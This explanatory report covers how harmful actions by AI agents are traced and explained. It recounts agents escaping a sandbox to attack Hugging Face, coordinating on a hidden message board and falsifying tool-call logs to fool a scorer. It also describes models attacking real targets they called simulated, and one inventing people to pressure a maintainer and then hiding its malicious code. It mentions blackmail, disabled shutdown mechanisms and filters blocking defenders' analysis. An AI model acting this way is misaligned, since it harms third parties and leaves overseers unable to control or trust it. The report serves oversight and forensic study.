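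FlashProve also proves less than a signature on a whole reply would. By default, a proof covers one token, the most probable continuation of a given text (Solberg, *Sable*, 2026). An optional setting checks every token in a stored reply, but by a looser standard. FlashProve doesn't check the random choices models normally make when choosing tokens, and a reply that someone has cut short still passes as complete.

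The proof also concerns a modified version of the model. Ordinary servers round numbers in ways that can change the output, so FlashProve replaces the model's arithmetic with exact integer arithmetic. Solberg reports that the integer version's most probable token differed from the original's at 6.8% and 9.4% of positions in two sets of text. Song (2026), in *FlashProve-Next*, objects that an honest provider may therefore be unable to prove an output that its ordinary servers produced. A failed proof would not show that a different model was responsible.

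Other systems make different compromises:

- Solberg's Sable proves a complete reply, including the random choices, and takes 41 to 50 times as long as generating the text. It suits open-weight models, because its proofs would eventually leak secret weights.
- Song's system checks random samples of the calculations that the provider's ordinary servers performed. At its default settings, a provider could substitute almost half the tokens in every reply and still pass.
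- Ong, Di Ferrante and colleagues (2025), in *TOPLOC*, store compact hashes of the model's internal calculations. Their method made no errors in their tests, but Song points out that the person checking needs the model's weights and the full prompt.
- Special hardware can sign a certificate of exactly which code is running, as Miller (2026), in *How to hunt for Backdoors in Private Inference*, describes. Users then have to trust the chip maker.

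These methods would help most in a dispute between a provider and its customer. If a company relied on harmful advice, a proof could establish whether the advertised model gave that advice. They would help less against a blackmailer, who is unlikely to attach a proof to a threat. The prompt matters too, because a model will often repeat a paragraph when instructed to. A proof would then correctly show that the model produced the paragraph, even though the person who wrote the prompt was the author.

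### From the model to the account

Chocron and colleagues point out that even a perfect watermark can show only which model wrote a text, not which account the model was working for.

One remedy is for agents to carry identifiers. The simplest kind is a line in each web request that names the software, but anyone can write a false name there. A stronger kind uses a private key registered to the business that deployed the agent. The agent's software signs each request, and the website checks the signature, so its operator knows whom to contact if something goes wrong. Anyone who steals the key can still impersonate that business.

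Identifiers also need wide adoption. Unless websites refuse unsigned requests, a malicious operator can leave the signature out. Even careful developers might not give every agent an identifier. The Claude model that uploaded a package to PyPI was supposed to be in a sealed environment, where a public identifier would have had no obvious use.

Chocron and colleagues propose a method that does not require every operator to register. It uses canaries, which are distinctive signals that an investigator places where the agent will read them. The procedure has four steps:

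1. An authorised investigator, such as a police force or a platform's abuse team, puts a canary in something the agent will read. It might be an unusual reference number in a reply to the agent's message.
2. The investigator notes when the agent read it.
3. The investigator asks AI vendors to search their logs for the canary within a short period around that time.
4. Each vendor looks up the accounts behind any matching sessions. It can then warn or suspend the customer, or pass the details on through the proper legal process.

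Security researchers have already used a similar technique to find leaks. Miller says HD Moore planted fake secrets in prompts to AI providers and watched for anyone who tried to use them. OpenRouter, which forwards customers' requests to many providers, disconnected three providers.

In the tests by Chocron and colleagues, the search found every reference code planted in a conversation. Getting the code to the model is harder, because an agent's software may first summarise a web page or strip out parts of it. When a language model extracted the text from web pages, the best-placed codes still got through more than 60% of the time.

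A hostile operator can destroy such codes by rewriting everything before the model sees it. For these cases the researchers use "semantic" canaries, such as a caller's mood or a web page's layout. The investigator picks several features at random from a longer list and keeps the selection secret from the operator. The vendor uses a classifier to look for sessions that contain enough of them. With five features, the tests gave these results:

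| Setting | Features needed for a match | Found, no evasion | Found after general rephrasing | Found after targeted rewriting | False matches |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Web pages | 4 | 96.9% | 96.2% | 93.9% | 10.6% |
| Conversations | 3 | 96.4% | 83.1% | 19.2% | 1.5% |
| Hacking exercises | 4 | 96.4% | 92.9% | 71.4% | 3.6% |

In targeted rewriting, the operator knows the full list of possible features but not which five the investigator chose. It works well in conversations, where each feature appears in only a few places, but it can make the agent worse at its job. In separate hacking tests with six and seven features, it reduced the agent's success rate from 39% to 17% and from 31% to 9%.

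The web and hacking results may somewhat overstate the classifier's performance, because the marked examples were longer than the unmarked ones and gave it more data. The false-match rate for hacking also comes from only 150 sessions.

The base-rate problem also arises when a vendor searches its logs. If 10,000 conversations were active at the right time, a 1.5% false-match rate would produce about 150 false matches alongside the real one. Requiring at least six of nine features to match lowered the rate to 0.2%, or about 20 false matches, but the search found only 79.0% of the marked conversations. The vendor would still need to review the candidates before suspending anyone. A second round of canaries would shorten the list, although a session that matched once by chance may be more likely than others to match again.

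The method works only while the agent is still reading messages or visiting predictable places. While MJ Rathbun was posting on GitHub, an investigator might have been able to leave a code in a comment and have a vendor search its logs for that code to find the operator's account. Because the operator switched between providers, the investigator would have had to ask several of them. The search fails if the vendor keeps no logs or the operator runs an open-weight model on their own hardware.

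Correctly identifying the account may not reveal who used it, since someone could have stolen it or opened it under a false name. It also doesn't show whether the account holder ordered the harmful act. When nobody has planted a canary, companies may still be able to connect an attack to a model by comparing credentials and hostnames in their separate logs, as they did after the Hugging Face intrusion.

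## The July 2026 Hugging Face intrusion and how it was traced

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing broke into Hugging Face's production systems. Hugging Face shut them out on 13 July and published an account three days later, but neither company realised until 20 July that the agents were OpenAI's.

The agents were working on ExploitGym, a set of 898 hacking tasks. In each task, a model has to exploit a specified flaw in software and retrieve a secret string, called a flag. Each agent was supposed to work alone in a sandbox, an isolated virtual computer without internet access. But the agents could install software packages through Artifactory, a server inside OpenAI that many of them shared. They used flaws in Artifactory to reach the internet. They then took over a test application that a customer of the cloud company Modal was running, and attacked Hugging Face from there.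 According to OpenAI's technical report, agents ran code on 41 of Hugging Face's data-processing servers and downloaded four private code repositories.

### What Hugging Face could tell

Hugging Face detected the intrusion with software that uses a language model to sort security alerts. Its *Security incident disclosure* (2026), published on 16 July, stated that an autonomous agent system had carried out the whole attack, taking many thousands of actions across numerous short-lived sandboxes. The company did not know which model the agents used. It might have been a commercial model whose restrictions someone had bypassed, or an open-weight model that had none.

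By then the company had used AI to analyse more than 17,000 recorded events. It first tried leading commercial models, but their providers' safety filters blocked the work because the evidence was full of real attack commands. It then ran an open-weight model, GLM-5.2, on its own machines and finished the analysis in hours, which it says would usually take days.

A fuller reconstruction followed on 27 July. It covers about 17,600 actions between 02:28 UTC on 9 July and 14:14 on 13 July, according to the summary quoted in *More on the OpenAI Agent’s Attack on Hugging Face* (Schneier, 2026). The reconstruction relied on logs from the hijacked application. Hugging Face's staff retrieved some of these while stopping the attack and matched them against the company's own server logs. This is why the reconstruction begins two days before the first confirmed leak from a Hugging Face server, which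 occurred at 04:38 on 11 July. By the daily counts in noze's *Hugging Face publishes the technical timeline of the intrusion*, 44% of the actions took place on 11 July. Fortune (2026) reports that most of the actions failed.

### How the two investigations met

On 17 July OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a worried customer to ask whether the intrusion had affected any of its data. Two days later, at 12:03 UTC, a monitoring tool at OpenAI flagged unusual activity by accounts linked to Artifactory. By then, agents were attacking OpenAI's own research systems. OpenAI describes this as separate activity that did not contribute to the break-in at Hugging Face. If the agents had stopped on 13 July, OpenAI might have taken much longer to discover its part in the Hugging Face intrusion.

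OpenAI's security staff followed up the alert and found that agents had been storing files in an account at another company, which the technical report calls Organization 1. On 20 July they found Hugging Face credentials among those files and contacted Hugging Face about them. The reply linked the two cases in three ways:

- Hugging Face had already revoked two of the credentials while dealing with its own intrusion.
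- The hostname (network name) of OpenAI's Artifactory server appeared in Hugging Face's evidence.
- The same Organization 1 account appeared there too.

Willison (2026), in *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack*, identifies the first of these as the moment when OpenAI learned it was responsible. On its own, a revoked credential is fairly weak evidence. Hugging Face had begun replacing other secrets as a precaution, and OpenAI's agents had collected some of their credentials from public web pages, where any attacker could have found them. The Organization 1 account is better evidence. Its password had also leaked publicly, but two unrelated intruders would be unlikely to pick the same account in the same week. The hostname is probably the best of the three, because an unrelated attacker would have had little reason to use the name of a server inside OpenAI's research environment.

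These matches led to a company, which could then look up the models in its own records. None of the matches came from a watermark, a writing style or any other trace of a particular model. OpenAI (2026) announced the connection on 21 July and named GPT-5.6 Sol, which is publicly available, and a more capable unreleased model.

### The earlier warnings

OpenAI's staff had seen signs of trouble three times before the attack.

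| Date | What staff saw | What happened next |
|---|---|---|
| Around 26 May | An agent exchanging messages with other agents through Artifactory, and agents reaching the internet without permission | The leaders who handled the July outage did not know about the message board |
| 27 June | Agents in an ExploitGym run scanning the internal network and using Artifactory to pass messages | On-call staff advised that the run did not need to stop |
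| 5 July | An Artifactory outage, then an unauthorised user account and other signs that agents had gained administrator control | Staff took the server offline, blocked the flaw they had found and built a replacement. Cybersecurity tests resumed on 7 July |

At 00:06 UTC on 8 July, agents were back on the internet.

OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) blames weaknesses in how the company escalated warnings. One team saw the messages in May and on-call staff saw them in June, but the leaders responsible for the July response did not realise that the agents were cooperating or why that mattered. They treated the outage as a server security problem and fixed the server.

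This mistake was probably easier to make because the agents had been told to hack something. An agent doing that job might scan a network, so a scan is weak evidence of misbehaviour, though it would be alarming from an agent that was supposed to be editing spreadsheets. Messages between agents that were supposed to be isolated were a much better clue, because they had no legitimate reason to communicate for the task.

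OpenAI had automated monitors that read models' chains of thought but was not running them on these tests. It estimates that its current monitors would have alerted the security team more than a day before the break-in at Hugging Face. The estimate may be somewhat optimistic, because OpenAI improved its monitoring for this kind of behaviour after studying the incident.

### 1,200 agents on a message board

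*Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) gives the most detailed account of the agents' behaviour. Two of the investigators work at METR and the third is chief scientist of Redwood Research, another AI safety organisation. They spent six days at OpenAI's offices and concentrated on 7 to 13 July.

The investigators found that an agent stuck on an impossible task had started the main message board on the evening of 8 July by asking for help. It wrote its request as the name of a folder on Artifactory, where other agents could see it. More than 50 agents were posting within a few hours. By the end of 13 July, about 1,200 agents had used the board, sending more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 had joined the attack on Hugging Face. About 95% of the agents involved were instances of one internal research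 model, which OpenAI had trained to be persistent and never meant to release. The other 5% were instances of GPT-5.6 Sol, although the investigators could not rule out a small contribution from other models.

Some of the agents directed others. While it was active, one agent sent about a tenth of all assignments on the board, and 9 of 30 randomly chosen agents had received work that traced back to it. A second agent posted working Hugging Face credentials on 10 July. A third, which called itself JAN183411, first ran its own commands on a Hugging Face server the next afternoon and then helped to coordinate the attack. More than 90% of the 533 agents then established on the board took part.

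The investigators could follow individual instances because most agents kept the same name throughout. But a name did not prove who wrote a message, since any agent could post under any name. On 13 July one agent admitted that it had accidentally impersonated another. Agents then began signing important messages with cryptographic keys, and by the end of the day 19 of them had sent 429 signed messages. The investigators could verify authorship more reliably by finding the action in an agent's transcript that had created the message.

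No agent reported the attack to a person. A search of all the transcripts found only three to six agents that had considered alerting anyone, although many had noted in their reasoning that the attack was outside their task.

### How complete the record was

OpenAI at first gave the investigators about 285 transcripts, which it had selected by searching for signs of the intrusion. Wijk and colleagues doubted that these were enough, so they picked random messages from the board and looked in the set for the agents that had written them. Most of those agents were missing. OpenAI repeated the check with a larger sample and estimated that the set held about 30% of the relevant activity. It then ran a simpler search for any ExploitGym transcript from those days that mentioned the board, and this brought the total to about 1,300.

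The investigators tested the larger set with another 100 random messages:

- For 93 messages, they found the exact action that had produced the message.
- For six, they found the agent that was probably responsible but not the action.
- For one, they found no author.

They concluded that the transcripts contained a bit over 90% of the activity on the board. A result of 93 in a sample of 100 is consistent with a true figure anywhere from about 86% to 97%. The check also covers only agents that posted on the board, so it could have missed an agent that attacked Hugging Face without posting there.

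Some transcripts ended too early. Others had gaps because an agent's virtual computer had been reset, wiping its recent history. Two of the 100 messages came from one agent that had lost part of its record this way. In its later reasoning, the agent mentions finding messages of its own that it did not remember sending.

The transcripts gave approximate start and end times but no times for individual actions, which made it hard to put events in order across hundreds of agents. The investigators estimated the missing times from timestamps the agents had seen, such as those in website replies. If an agent saw 10:00 at step 200 and 10:30 at step 260, they would place step 220 at 10:10. They tested the method by hiding about 139,000 known times and estimating them from the others. Half of the estimates were within about 12 seconds and 99.8% were within five minutes, but the worst was off by about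 nine hours. Errors are probably larger where an agent rarely saw a timestamp, and the test included few such stretches.

### Falsified entries

In at least 96 transcripts, about 7%, an agent had falsified tool-call entries. All the cases the investigators found were small tests and easy to recognise. The true number is probably higher, since the search missed some falsified entries that the investigators already knew about.

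The agents expected an automated scorer to read their transcripts and fail them for cheating, so they looked for ways to make a stolen flag appear legitimate. As far as their reasoning shows, they were not trying to mislead human investigators. Many of them discussed the plan in their chains of thought, which they made no apparent attempt to disguise. An agent that also kept the plan out of its chain of thought would have been much harder to catch.

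The two main reports seem to conflict on how far the falsification reached. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its graders and monitors see. But Wijk and colleagues found altered results in the transcripts OpenAI gave them. Both statements can be true only if the graders and monitors read a different record from those transcripts.

This matters for attribution because investigators normally trust the record of a tool call more than a model's description of what it did. For actions that reached Hugging Face, they could compare a transcript with Hugging Face's own logs. Many other actions happened entirely inside OpenAI's systems, where agents had gained administrator control of Artifactory. OpenAI copied the message board on 20 July, after agents had gained that control, so the agents could have edited or deleted messages first. The investigators saw only failed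 attempts to do this, but they had no transcripts from the final week.

### AI analysts, including a participant

Many of the transcripts ran to millions of tokens, far more than the three investigators could read in six days, so they gave most of the analysis to agents running GPT-5.6 Sol. The agents wrote well over a thousand pages of findings. The investigators read selected passages themselves and checked what they could.

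The analysis agents made serious mistakes. One left a large amount of data out of a draft chart, and another described nonexistent differences between two sets of transcripts. They also tended to adopt the point of view of whichever agent they were reading about. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to a private Hugging Face repository and labeled it to look like a routine diagnostic. The analysis agent's summary did not make clear that this was deceptive.

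GPT-5.6 Sol had also taken part in the attack. Wijk and colleagues found no case in which it lied to them, but they were not confident they would have noticed. They also worried that reading about agents helping one another might encourage it to protect those agents. Even an honest model may have blind spots about the behaviour of its own copies. Hugging Face did not have this problem because it used GLM-5.2, a model from a different developer. Having such a model analyse a sample of OpenAI's transcripts would have been a useful check.

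### Which answers came quickly

Within three days of ending the attack, Hugging Face established without OpenAI's help that an AI had carried it out. It could not find out which model was responsible until OpenAI came forward. OpenAI named the models on 21 July, but did not publish how many instances had taken part and what each of the main ones had done until late August. Those details depended on transcripts that only OpenAI had.

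It is harder to say on whose behalf the agents acted. They were running OpenAI's test, but nobody at OpenAI had told them to attack Hugging Face, and their instructions allowed them to use only the flaw specified in each task. Some received orders from other agents. In an analysis of 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 25 gave an assignment or a division of labour as one of their reasons. Legal responsibility for the attack is also unsettled. Schneier asks why the authorities are not charging OpenAI under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act, the main American law against hacking, and compares the case to the Morris worm of 1988, another experiment that escaped from a lab.

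In July both companies believed that the agents had wanted to steal the test's solutions, but this explanation turned out to be incomplete. Many agents had already worked out their flags by other means. They expected a scorer to check how they had obtained the flags, and they hoped to find information at Hugging Face that would help them get past it. OpenAI's version of the test had no such check, so they could have just submitted the flags.

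Of the same 100 agents, 97 showed interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or records of earlier attempts. About 60% were mainly trying to learn about the scorer and about 30% to find solutions or records, although the investigators did not check these classifications closely. Hugging Face would have struggled to tell the two motives apart using only its own logs, because both would lead an agent to search for much the same files.

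A Hugging Face employee told Fortune that every destructive command the agents sent to its cloud services was in a mode that only simulates the result. This suggests that the agents were not trying to cause damage, but the evidence is only moderately strong because an intruder who wanted to avoid being noticed might also simulate a command first.

It is still partly unclear why the research model was disposed to behave this way. OpenAI found that probing of off-limits systems had become more common during one of its training runs, and that training had sometimes rewarded it. The outside investigators could not test this explanation in the most direct way, by rerunning the model, because OpenAI had taken the reasonable precaution of shutting it down and encrypting it after the attack.

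The logs leave little doubt that the agents' actions caused the break-in, but they are much less useful for deciding which agents were necessary to it. Agents copied one another's methods. For example, a GPT-5.6 Sol agent repeated the technique that JAN183411 had used to run commands. Removing any single agent might therefore have made little difference, so almost none of them would individually count as a cause under the but-for test. It is also unclear how far the attack would have gone if Hugging Face had not intervened, because a large share of the agents, including the main coordinators, stopped simultaneously at about 01:30 UTC on 12 July, more than a day before Hugging Face locked them out. The investigators suspect that some outside process ended the runs, but they don't know what it was.

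## Telling misalignment from mistake, instruction and hijacking

OpenAI's first explanation of its agents' motives was incomplete, but Anthropic had to revise its account of its own incidents much more. On 30 July 2026, Anthropic described the incidents as closer to operational failures, because the models seemed to have mistaken the real systems they attacked for part of a simulation. In September, after studying the same transcripts for longer, it concluded that the models had shown two forms of misalignment.

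A record can prove what a model did without showing why. *If we had a misalignment warning shot*, an essay on model forensics (investigating why a model took a harmful action), gives the example of a model that deletes the code its developer uses to monitor it. If the model was confused and only trying to make the program faster, a simple filter that holds destructive commands until a person approves them should be enough. But if it was trying to escape monitoring, it would look for a way around the filter, and the developer would need stronger and more expensive protections.

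### Six explanations

Suppose an agent sends a company's customer records to an outside address. There are at least six possible explanations:

- Misalignment: the agent's own aims or dispositions led it to act against what its developer or user wanted. It might have ignored a rule in order to finish its task.
- Mistake: the agent took the address for the company's backup service.
- A user's instruction: an employee asked for the transfer. Anthropic (2026) calls this kind of case "harmful compliance" and separates it from cases in which a model pursues its own motives.
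- Injected instructions: a web page or email that the agent read contained hidden text with an order to send the records.
- Tampered training: someone slipped examples into the training data that taught the model to do this.
- A misconfigured environment: the agent was working on what it took for a test copy full of invented customers, but someone had connected it to the real database.

More than one of these explanations can apply to the same incident. In Anthropic's incidents, the misconfiguration explains how the models could reach real companies, but not why they attacked them, since a model that recognised it had reached a real company could have stopped.

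Most of the causes that Dehghantanha and Homayoun list are attacks, such as poisoned training data and prompt injection. They add a "null hypothesis" in which the model works as built and does harm without any attack. They don't list misalignment separately, so an investigator who ruled out everything except the null hypothesis would still have to decide between misalignment and mistake.

### What different investigators can rule out

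The same paper sorts investigators by what they can access. Usually only the developer has white-box access, which covers the model's weights, training data and development process. A business that deploys someone else's model typically has grey-box access, which covers the logs, prompts, consulted documents and tool records. An outside regulator often has only black-box access, which covers the system's inputs and outputs. These levels of access apply to the six explanations roughly as follows.

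| Explanation | Most useful evidence | Access normally needed |
|---|---|---|
| User's instruction | Prompts and system prompt | Grey-box |
| Injected instructions | Web pages, emails and documents as the agent received them | Grey-box |
| Misconfigured environment | Network settings, permissions, tool records | Grey-box |
| Tampered training | Training data, comparison of the weights with an earlier version | White-box |
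| Mistake or misalignment | The transcript, and reruns of the same model under changed conditions | Grey-box if the provider still offers that exact model, otherwise white-box |

In Dehghantanha and Homayoun's hypothetical case, a financial assistant steers clients toward a fraudulent product. The firm that deployed it finds that the suspect entry in its document store does not reproduce the behaviour on its own and that the transaction checks ran as configured, which weakens two of the explanations. The provider then traces the steering to poisoned examples in the fine-tuning data.

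The regulator builds a model that imitates the original, and can show that the assistant steered clients systematically. But the regulator can't tell whether the cause was the model itself or what it read, and the provider has since updated the model. The paper rates the three conclusions as high, medium and low confidence. The case is invented, so these ratings illustrate the reasoning and don't measure how often each investigator would be right.

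Even the provider can only approximately trace a large model's behaviour back to training examples, and the paper treats the results as indicators, not proof of cause. Tracing also would not show whether a model knew that it was doing something its user would object to. Anthropic used four other methods to investigate that.

### Reading the chain of thought

In its July account, Anthropic relied on what the models had written. During the PyPI upload, for example, Claude Mythos 5 kept calling the internet a simulation, and it treated the security scanners that installed its package as actors in the exercise.

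A model would write this sentence whether it sincerely believed it or had talked itself into it, so the sentence is little help in telling the two apart. Anthropic later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims "based solely on what Claude said it believed".

To find out whether Mythos 5 could have recognised the evidence of a real system, researchers showed each tool result from the incident, without the rest of the transcript, to a separate instance of the same model. These instances judged 79% of the results to be likely signs of a real system. During the incident, the model clearly labelled incoming evidence as real in only three cases, about 1% of its actions. In 72% of its actions it described the evidence as part of the simulation, and in 27% it did not address the question.

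The gap between 79% and 1% somewhat overstates the bias, because the separate instances had to answer the question, while the original could ignore it. The original also had reason to be sceptical, because the people running the test had told it that it was offline. A person in a training exercise might discount a few odd signs for the same reason. Discounting hundreds is harder to excuse, especially as the model never ran a systematic test after reaching the internet.

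The same excuse applies to a second model, Anthropic's internal research model, which broke into a third party's system. It did better than the first, spending about 50,000 tokens testing whether the internet was real. It labelled 31% of the evidence from that period as real, while separate instances that saw each piece alone labelled 66% as real. It still reached the wrong answer, and did so again in 75% of reruns.

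### Asking follow-up questions

An investigator can also stop a transcript partway through, insert a question and see how the model answers. Anthropic asked Mythos 5 at many points whether its actions might affect real systems. Shortly after the model committed to its plan to publish a package on PyPI, it acknowledged this possibility in about 88% of answers. The figure fell to about 15% by action 250 and was near zero when the model published the package at around action 1,400. By then the model had gathered more evidence that the systems were real, so the fall is hard to explain as an honest change of mind.

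The answers also depended on who would supposedly read them. When the researchers presented the question as a private note that operators would not see, the share of answers that acknowledged possible harm rose from 13% to 27%. When the model admitted some risk, often as a hedge such as a 10% chance, the researchers asked why it was continuing. It withdrew the admission in 56% of these cases and stopped or limited what it was doing in only 7%.

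These answers contradict one another, so they cannot all be honest reports of one belief, but we can't tell from them which is the honest one. A model may also agree with whatever the question suggests. Claude Opus 4.7 attacked a real company with nearly the same name as its fictional target, and in 75% of its answers it told the researchers that it had authorisation. When they asked who had granted it, the model conceded every time that its actions were not permitted, but it may have realised this only when they asked.

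### Changing the evidence and running the model again

If Mythos 5 attacked because it thought the target was simulated, then weakening that belief should have made it attack less. Anthropic tested this by resampling. Researchers went back to the moment before the model committed to the PyPI plan, edited the preceding results and let it continue:

- With added signs that the system was real, such as genuine certificate details, the share of reruns in which the model wrote that the target might be real rose from about 11% to 88%. It went on to act outside the sandbox in about 45% of reruns, the same as before.
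- With a line stating outright that the host was live on the public internet and not an emulation, it never uploaded the package by the original route. In 22% of reruns it looked for a simulated place to upload it instead.

The second result is good evidence that the model was not indifferent to attacking real systems. The first suggests that a strong suspicion was not enough to stop it. Anthropic calls this recklessness, meaning a readiness to keep trying to solve the task even when doing so could cause harm. It calls the related habit of interpreting evidence to justify continuing "biased reasoning".

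Some of the behaviour may have been closer to inertia. When the researchers reminded Mythos 5 which systems were in scope, it stopped in 90% of reruns if the reminder was the last thing it had read, but in only 40% if three of its own turns came after the reminder.

The same method pointed to a different cause for Opus 4.7, which seems to have gone ahead because it assumed it had permission. The model already thought the company was real, so adding a record of the company's years-old web domain made almost no difference. Opus 4.7 acted against the target in about 67% of reruns with the record and 69% without it. A banner stating that access was not permitted cut the figure to about 23%, and in nearly all of those reruns the model read without changing anything. A direct note from the operator cut the figure to zero.

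Reruns can also show how likely a model was to repeat a reassuring act. When Anthropic replayed the moment when the internal research model had stopped its attack, the model stopped again within ten actions in only 5.5% of reruns. If it had an independent 5.5% chance of stopping in every ten actions, it would have had about a 43% chance of stopping within 100 actions and an 82% chance within 300. If its decisions were strongly correlated, it might have continued indefinitely. Anthropic doesn't know which is closer to the truth.

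Resampling does not depend on the model's honesty, but its results are easy to misread. The edited transcripts still contained the model's earlier misbehaviour, which may have encouraged more of it, and another model invented the results of new tool calls. A change that seems to have no effect may also matter in combination with others. In *Why Did My Model Do That?*, Singh, Kroiz and colleagues studied Kimi K2.5, a model from the Chinese company Moonshot, as it edited a funding pitch for a company whose product served mass surveillance in Myanmar. The model disclosed the surveillance to investors in 65% of runs. Changing the country to Sweden had no effect at first, but it lowered the disclosure rate noticeably once the researchers had removed several stronger motives.

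### Looking inside the model

The fourth method is to read the model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text. Anthropic's main tool, a natural language autoencoder, turns activations into a descriptive paragraph. Mythos 5 explicitly called its environment simulated in 234 actions, and in 44 of them (19%) the tool's description indicated that the environment was real. A second tool, which measures how closely an activation resembles those that usually precede a given word, detected slightly more signs of uncertainty than in comparable text.

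Both results are consistent with a model having doubts that it did not write down. But the autoencoder's descriptions can be false, and some have an innocent reading. It described certain answers as "building a justification for continuing", which also fairly summarizes any text arguing that the environment is simulated. Anthropic treats the autoencoder evidence as weak and says it trusts the chain of thought and follow-up answers most, because researchers have more experience interpreting them. The resampling results seem to be stronger evidence, since they compare what the same model did under different conditions.

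### Whether recklessness counts as misalignment

*If we had a misalignment warning shot* defines misalignment more narrowly than Anthropic does. It classifies a bad action as misalignment if the system knowingly violated the user's intent, and as a mistake if the system caused harm without realising it. Several of Anthropic's findings might be classified differently under this definition.

| Model | What it seems to have believed | Verdict if misalignment requires knowledge | Anthropic's assessment |
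|---|---|---|---|
| Opus 4.7 | The company was real and the attack was authorised | Probably a mistake | Reckless, because it never checked its authorisation |
| Internal research model | The internet was a replica | Probably a mistake, until it recognised a real company and stopped | Biased reasoning, with some concern for real-world effects |
| Mythos 5 | Unclear. It usually wrote that the internet was simulated but sometimes admitted a risk | Unresolved | Biased reasoning and recklessness, the most serious case |

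The narrower definition has no obvious place for a model that thinks it might be doing harm. If Mythos 5 really put the chance at 10%, it realised that it could be attacking real systems but did not know that it was. Criminal law treats this separately as recklessness, and a person who ignores a serious known risk can be guilty of it without having intended the harm.

Each definition suits a different decision. A developer choosing how to retrain a model needs to know whether it was reckless, because a reckless model will cause more harm if nobody corrects it. Someone judging whether a model might deliberately undermine its overseers needs to know whether it knowingly broke the rules. Anthropic found no goals beyond the assigned task and no attempt to evade oversight, so its September verdict is much milder than the word "misalignment" may suggest.

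What "knew" means for a model is also uncertain. *If we had a misalignment warning shot* points out that one part of a model's computation might drive an act while another represents disapproval of it. The essay therefore treats a motive as any simple factor that helps explain a model's behaviour across many situations. Motives in this sense can be tested for, but finding one doesn't establish whether the model was aware of it. Anthropic reports that its researchers sometimes disagreed on such questions.

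### Alarming behaviour with benign explanations

The essay lists ten cases of worrying behaviour for which researchers later found a benign explanation. Among them are:

- Claude Opus 4.5 invented search results after researchers fed it defamatory material about Anthropic. This looked like deception, but the model had taken the material for a prompt injection, which its training had taught it to ignore.
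- Some models disabled a mechanism that would have shut them down while they solved maths problems. They were unsure whether the task or the shutdown instruction came first, and stopped when researchers told them.
- Claude Opus 4.1 blackmailed people who threatened to delete it in 86% of runs. The rate fell to 18% without a line in the prompt that told the model to consider what its situation implied for its ability to pursue its goals.

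The list is a good reason to start with a low estimate of how likely misalignment is, but it doesn't give a rate, because the writers chose the cases to make this point. "Benign" is also a broad label in the list. One entry concerns Claude Mythos Preview, which took overly aggressive actions because its drive to finish the user's task outweighed the risks. Anthropic now cites reckless acts by the same model as an earlier sign of the misalignment it found in its incidents.

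In the essay's most detailed case, researchers asked Kimi K2 Thinking, another Moonshot model, to add an automatic type checker to a software library and commit the change. The library's many existing type errors blocked the commit. The model was supposed to fix them, but in 13% of runs it found a workaround, often after writing that fixing them would be a lot of work.

The researchers first tested whether the model was avoiding effort or had misunderstood the task. It took the shortcut less often when there were fewer errors, as expected if it was avoiding effort. When asked about the same situation in the third person, it never answered that the errors ought to stay, which it should sometimes have done if it had misunderstood.

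They then tested whether Kimi knew that the developer would object by letting it choose how widely a reviewer would look at its work. If it knew, it should have picked a narrow review more often after cheating, but it did not. They concluded that the laziness was real but found no substantial evidence of misalignment.

The second conclusion is less certain than the first because Kimi may have suspected a test, misunderstood the choice or been unwilling to cover up something it knew was wrong. *Model Incrimination*, the paper behind the essay, studies six such environments and acknowledges that these possibilities limit its confidence. Nobody knows the true motive in these cases, so the paper's standard of evidence is whether independent experiments agree.

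### How often newer models do it

A disposition should show up again in similar situations, while a one-off confusion may not. Anthropic built simulated hacking exercises that could only be solved by going outside the permitted scope, and counted the runs in which a model did something severely harmful, such as planting a malicious package or breaking into a third party's system. Mythos 5 did so in 82% of runs, compared with 31% for the newer Claude Opus 5 and 33% for Mythos 5.1.

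However, newer models were not always better. Opus 4.6 and Opus 4.7, both older than Mythos 5, had rates of 21% and 22%. The improvement was clearer in a separate test of whether models would try to leave a sandbox. The rate there was 59% for Mythos 5, 15% for Opus 5 and zero for Mythos 5.1.

These rates are probably higher than they would be in normal use, because the software running the exercises tried to draw out bad behaviour. The models also took severely harmful actions only when they wrote that at least part of the situation was fake, which in this case was true. The test can therefore show that a model is willing to attack what it considers a simulation, but it is weaker evidence of what the model would do to a target it considered real.

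Anthropic also searched Mythos 5's training for what caused its biased reasoning and found no single cause, but it did find one likely contributor. The company had left out some training exercises that reward a model for accepting that a task is impossible, partly because it feared they made the model lazy. A version trained with more of these exercises averaged 2.8 on a ten-point scale of biased reasoning, compared with 4.1 for Mythos 5. This is fairly good evidence that training affected the tendency, but getting it required access that outside investigators would not normally have.

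### The AISI incident

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) had its own incident in July 2026, which the law firm Lowenstein Sandler compares with those at OpenAI and Anthropic. OpenAI blamed a software flaw for letting its agents online, and Anthropic blamed a configuration error. AISI had deliberately given its agents internet access and switched off the providers' filters against hacking, so no containment measure failed.

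According to AISI's *Incident Report*, agents took 19 unauthorised actions against real people and organisations. In the worst case, Mythos 5 tried to insert malicious code into an open-source project and invented people to pressure a maintainer into approving it, but the maintainer refused. AISI blames the agents' persistence, a difficult task and the lack of an explicit ban on such behaviour. In some runs, a faulty prompt also led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. But agents misbehaved in other runs too, even when they had what they needed to solve the task properly, so the faulty prompt cannot be the whole explanation.

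All the models faced the same kind of task, but Mythos 5 acted out of bounds in nine of its 43 runs, OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in one of 35, and the other five models in none of their 44. This suggests that the behavior depended on something about Mythos 5 as well as on the environment. The evidence is weaker than it looks, because most of the actions came from one sustained effort and later agents reused accounts that earlier ones had left behind.

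When people questioned the malicious code, the agent edited its earlier posts to make them look harmless. This resembles the cover-up that researchers looked for in Kimi and did not find. But the agent was hiding from the maintainer, and it might have done the same if it thought the maintainer was a character in an exercise. AISI cannot yet say when, or to what extent, the agent understood that it was dealing with real people. Lowenstein Sandler notes that the provider gave AISI only a summary of the model's reasoning, which may be less faithful than the original.

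### How far to trust a chain of thought

The chain of thought is often the best place to start when working out why a model acted, but it is unreliable. In the funding-pitch study, removing the ethical concerns reduced Kimi K2.5's disclosures more than any other single change, yet ethics was not the most common stated reason. Singh and colleagues conclude that stated reasons can hide what drives a decision.

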